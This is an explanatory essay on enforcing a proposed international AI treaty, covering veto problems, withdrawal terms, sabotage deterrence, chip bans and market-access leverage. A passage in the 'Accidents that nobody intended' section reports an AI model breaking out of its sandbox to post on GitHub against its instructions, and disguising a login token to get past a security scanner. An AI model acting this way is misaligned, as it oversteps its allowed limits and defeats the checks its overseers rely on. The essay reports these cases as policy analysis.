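The Korea Times opinion article *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If these figures are about right, the two states that can block any finding against themselves hold about 90 percent of the capacity the agreement is meant to control. A fifth of American capacity would equal all of China's, so if even a small share of American capacity escaped the controls, it could matter as much as open defiance by China.

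Suppose Chinese intelligence finds signs of a forbidden training run in Virginia. China complains, and the United States replies within five days that the site is a military facility doing permitted work. The United States then blocks a challenge inspection and a finding of violation. China may still act alone under Article XII, and the United States has promised not to retaliate against a measured strike. But any American president would be very unlikely to keep that promise after Chinese missiles hit Virginia, and so would a Chinese leader after American missiles hit China.

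Acheson's objection to the Baruch Plan applies here too. Unlike Baruch's plan, the MIRI draft lets both great powers keep a veto, which gives other governments grounds for complaint. India or France would have to tolerate strikes on its own data centres under the treaty's rules, while the United States and China could block their use against themselves. The draft lets the Council take in more members, which would soften the complaint but add more vetoes.

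If one of the two powers cheated, the main penalty would be that the other abandoned the agreement too. Iklé thought this response too weak to deter cheating.

Scher and colleagues mention alternatives that fit this case better but left them out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would shut the chips down permanently. New chips could carry locks that disable them unless several parties keep renewing a licence. Or both countries could put their most important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if one side violated the treaty.

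The licence is probably the most promising of these. Like snapback, it makes the penalty the default, so nobody has to win a vote or launch a missile. The United States and China could each refuse to renew the other's licences. However, a government could abuse that power in an unrelated trade dispute, and a hacker who got into the system could switch off a large part of another country's economy. The chips would also have to resist tampering by a state that holds them, which verification experts do not think current chips can do.

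### The argument for an open threat

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stating the threat of force in the treaty, though most treaties leave it implicit. The threat deters better if everybody knows about it, and a written clause can include limits that an unwritten threat would lack. They add that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The second reason is the stronger one. Israel and the United States attacked Iran without any agreed list of conditions. Under Article XII, critics could at least have asked to see a public statement of when the attacks would stop. The limits could also reassure the target, since the draft promises that attacks will end once the work does. But that promise depends on the attacker's judgement, and Libya's experience would worry any government that relied on the promise.

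It is less certain whether the threat would deter. Scher and colleagues list as precedents the sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the June 2025 strikes on Iran and the four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998. These show that states will act against weapons programmes, but the results were discouraging. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes, and Iraq had no stockpile left to bomb in 1998. Chips may be a better target than uranium, since a large data centre is conspicuous, fragile and expensive to replace. But a trained model is a file, so an attack that came too late would destroy the building and leave copies of the model elsewhere.

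An open threat may also put governments off joining. *The AI regulator's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models the choice facing AI developers and finds that larger fines deter cheating but may discourage participation, whereas better detection deters cheating without that drawback. In the earlier example with a one in ten chance of a false accusation, doubling the penalty from 30 to 60 cuts the pq needed for deterrence from 0.325 to about 0.23, but raises an honest party's expected loss from 3 to 6. A party that values the agreement at 5 would therefore join under the smaller penalty but not the larger one. An air strike is a very large penalty, so cautious governments would sign only if the evidence behind a strike had to be very good.

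### Leaving without the chips

Article XV gives states the usual right to withdraw over "extraordinary events", but it requires 12 months' notice instead of the three months required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the departing state must help the other parties ensure that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must either permanently disable its larger chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or move them abroad to a place the Executive Council approves. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves.

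Unlike a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state leaving the proposed AI treaty could not keep the industry it had built up as a member. Scher and colleagues concede that these duties go beyond any withdrawal clause they could find. They cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a former party, but the Security Council imposed those, and its powers do not depend on membership of any treaty.

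The clause is hardest on a party that leaves because another has cheated. If the United States discovered a secret Chinese project, Article XV would require it to spend its last year as a party disabling its data centres or moving them to a place that China had approved, while China kept whatever it had hidden. No American government would do this. The United States would probably claim a material breach and suspend its obligations, as it did with the INF Treaty, and Article XV would never apply.

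The clause might also deter smaller countries. If the Netherlands withdrew, the clause would arguably cover ASML's factory, on which the world's leading chipmakers depend. A country with few chips could sign without much worry, but one with a large industry and some doubts about the agreement would be safer outside because it would have no duty to dismantle anything, though it would still face export controls and the threat of force. To keep such countries in, negotiators would probably have to weaken the duty to something like continued inspections after withdrawal.

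### Accidents that nobody intended

The draft is about superintelligence, and its enforcement clauses offer little help with the harm that existing models can do. *The AI regulator's dilemma* describes an OpenAI model that spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted a public request on the code-sharing site GitHub against its instructions. In another case it split up and disguised a login token to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused access inside the company and began to monitor whole sequences of the model's actions. In July 2026 several developers described models that tried to escape restricted environments or reach outside systems, writes Lee, in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*

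If such a model broke into a hospital network in another country, that country's government could hardly call this an activity aimed at superintelligence, so Article XII would not apply. Nor should it, because a computer break-in does not justify air strikes. Article XI would help only if someone had also broken a rule of the agreement. As supporters of the draft can argue, its training limit would have prevented models this strong if it had been adopted in time. But the draft lets existing models stay in use, and these now include the ones that misbehaved.

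The closest thing to a rule for this case is a set of 11 voluntary norms that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, one of them says that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts against computer systems. This norm would not apply to a government that learned of the break-in from the news, because it did not knowingly allow it.

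Liability would suit such accidents better than sanctions. Interviewed in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the German international lawyer Silja Vöneky distinguishes fines, which give companies a reason to follow rules, from liability, which decides who pays when AI causes serious damage across a border. She thinks nobody has settled whether the company, the state or both should pay. Space law offers a model, since a state that launches a satellite is liable for damage the satellite does on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. Liability would be useless if a disaster left nobody alive to claim compensation, but most accidents are smaller.

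Two recent articles in Just Security approach the problem through ordinary regulation. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, by Koh and Walton (2026), treats the warnings from company leaders as a reason for urgent international legal work. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), is more specific and argues that rules can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Such rules have a practical advantage over a trigger like the one in Article XII, because an auditor can establish that a company skipped a required test without proving what the company was aiming at, and can do so before anyone gets hurt.

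### Sabotage without a treaty

Some strategists think the threat of force could restrain AI without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project because they could not risk letting it succeed. Since every state knows this, none should expect such a bid to work. The sabotage would start with spying and covert interference with training. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally to strikes on data centres. The paper suggests that governments make these steps known in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

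Deterrence by sabotage needs no consent, council or inspectors, and it is close to what a frightened government might do anyway. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, while a saboteur has to strike first, relying on intelligence about work inside a building. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, questions the analogy. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues that the danger point has to come early enough for rivals to see it. Outsiders can watch a data centre being built, but they may not notice when the AI inside it begins to do the research.

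Sabotage also has to succeed each time the developer tries again. Suppose each attempt to build a forbidden system has an 80 percent chance of being caught and stopped, and the developer starts again every time. The chance that sabotage succeeds five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. A delay is valuable only if somebody uses the time, for example to negotiate an agreement.

The two approaches are less opposed than they seem. The MIRI draft keeps the same threat and adds inspectors, a complaints procedure and conditions for stopping. These additions make false alarms less likely, so a government that expects sabotage either way would be better off with them.

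### Pauses, chip bans and market access

Milder designs target companies or the supply of chips. Under the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a network of government AI safety institutes could pause the development of a model whose risks were unacceptable. This gives the decision to technical experts, but they work for the governments whose companies they would have to stop. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that the American testing centre has been renamed twice and sits inside the Commerce Department, while President Trump has said that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. An institute in that position is unlikely to halt an American company's most valuable project. According to The Korea Times, nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark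 for an institute to apply.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and three colleagues, includes an international AI tribunal as well as a commission to run the treaty. The tribunal's judges would be more impartial than the two-member Council in the MIRI draft, but they would be no more able than the International Court of Justice to make a great power obey.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting access to chips as the penalty. An International AI Agency would monitor each country's rules for frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement, built on existing export controls, would bar countries without certified rules from importing advanced chips. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, and conditions favor it while a handful of companies control the chip supply. The ban takes effect at the border and requires no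 military force. It would not work on the United States, which controls much of the supply, and it would become less effective against China as Chinese chipmaking advances.

Countries that make neither chips nor leading models could use access to their markets as leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept tests before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). No great power has to agree, and each government can enforce the rule with its own regulators. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

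Exclusion from major markets would probably worry companies more than fines. Kornbluh reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A fine of $3 billion would be 0.2 percent of that, but losing India, Japan and Europe together would hurt much more. She also quotes a warning in the company's filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". An auditor who insisted on adequate verification would have to exclude such models, and it is unclear whether businesses in the countries enforcing the ban would be willing to do without them.

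The table compares the four designs that settle the most questions.

| | MIRI draft | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Secure Chips Agreement | Market access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | For force: activity aimed at superintelligence | A rival's bid for AI dominance | No certified national rules | A model without tests or audits |
| Judge | The attacker, then the Council | Each state for itself | International AI Agency | Regulators in each market |
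| Sanctions | More monitoring, loss of chips, trade measures | None | No imports of advanced chips | Exclusion from the market |
| Force | Yes, by any party | Yes, up to strikes on data centres | No | No |
| Exit | 12 months' notice, giving up chips | No treaty to leave | Loss of chip imports | The company stops selling there |

Enforcement through market access has two large gaps. It applies only when a company sells a model, so it would miss a dangerous model that the company or its government kept for its own use. It also works poorly on models that people can download for free. The Indian Express observes that open Chinese models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any regime that covers only Western developers. It proposes a layered system of national laws, common testing thresholds and mandatory incident reporting, with inspections modelled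 on the IAEA's only for the most capable systems.

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its own draft in one step either. In its outline, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. Next, they set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They negotiate a binding agreement and bring in other countries only after testing inspection methods together. The two countries' planned hotline for AI accidents, which Lee calls a noteworthy result of an otherwise thin summit, would belong to the second stage. The outline contains no penalties for breaking the early promises, so a violator would risk little more than exposure and the end of the talks.
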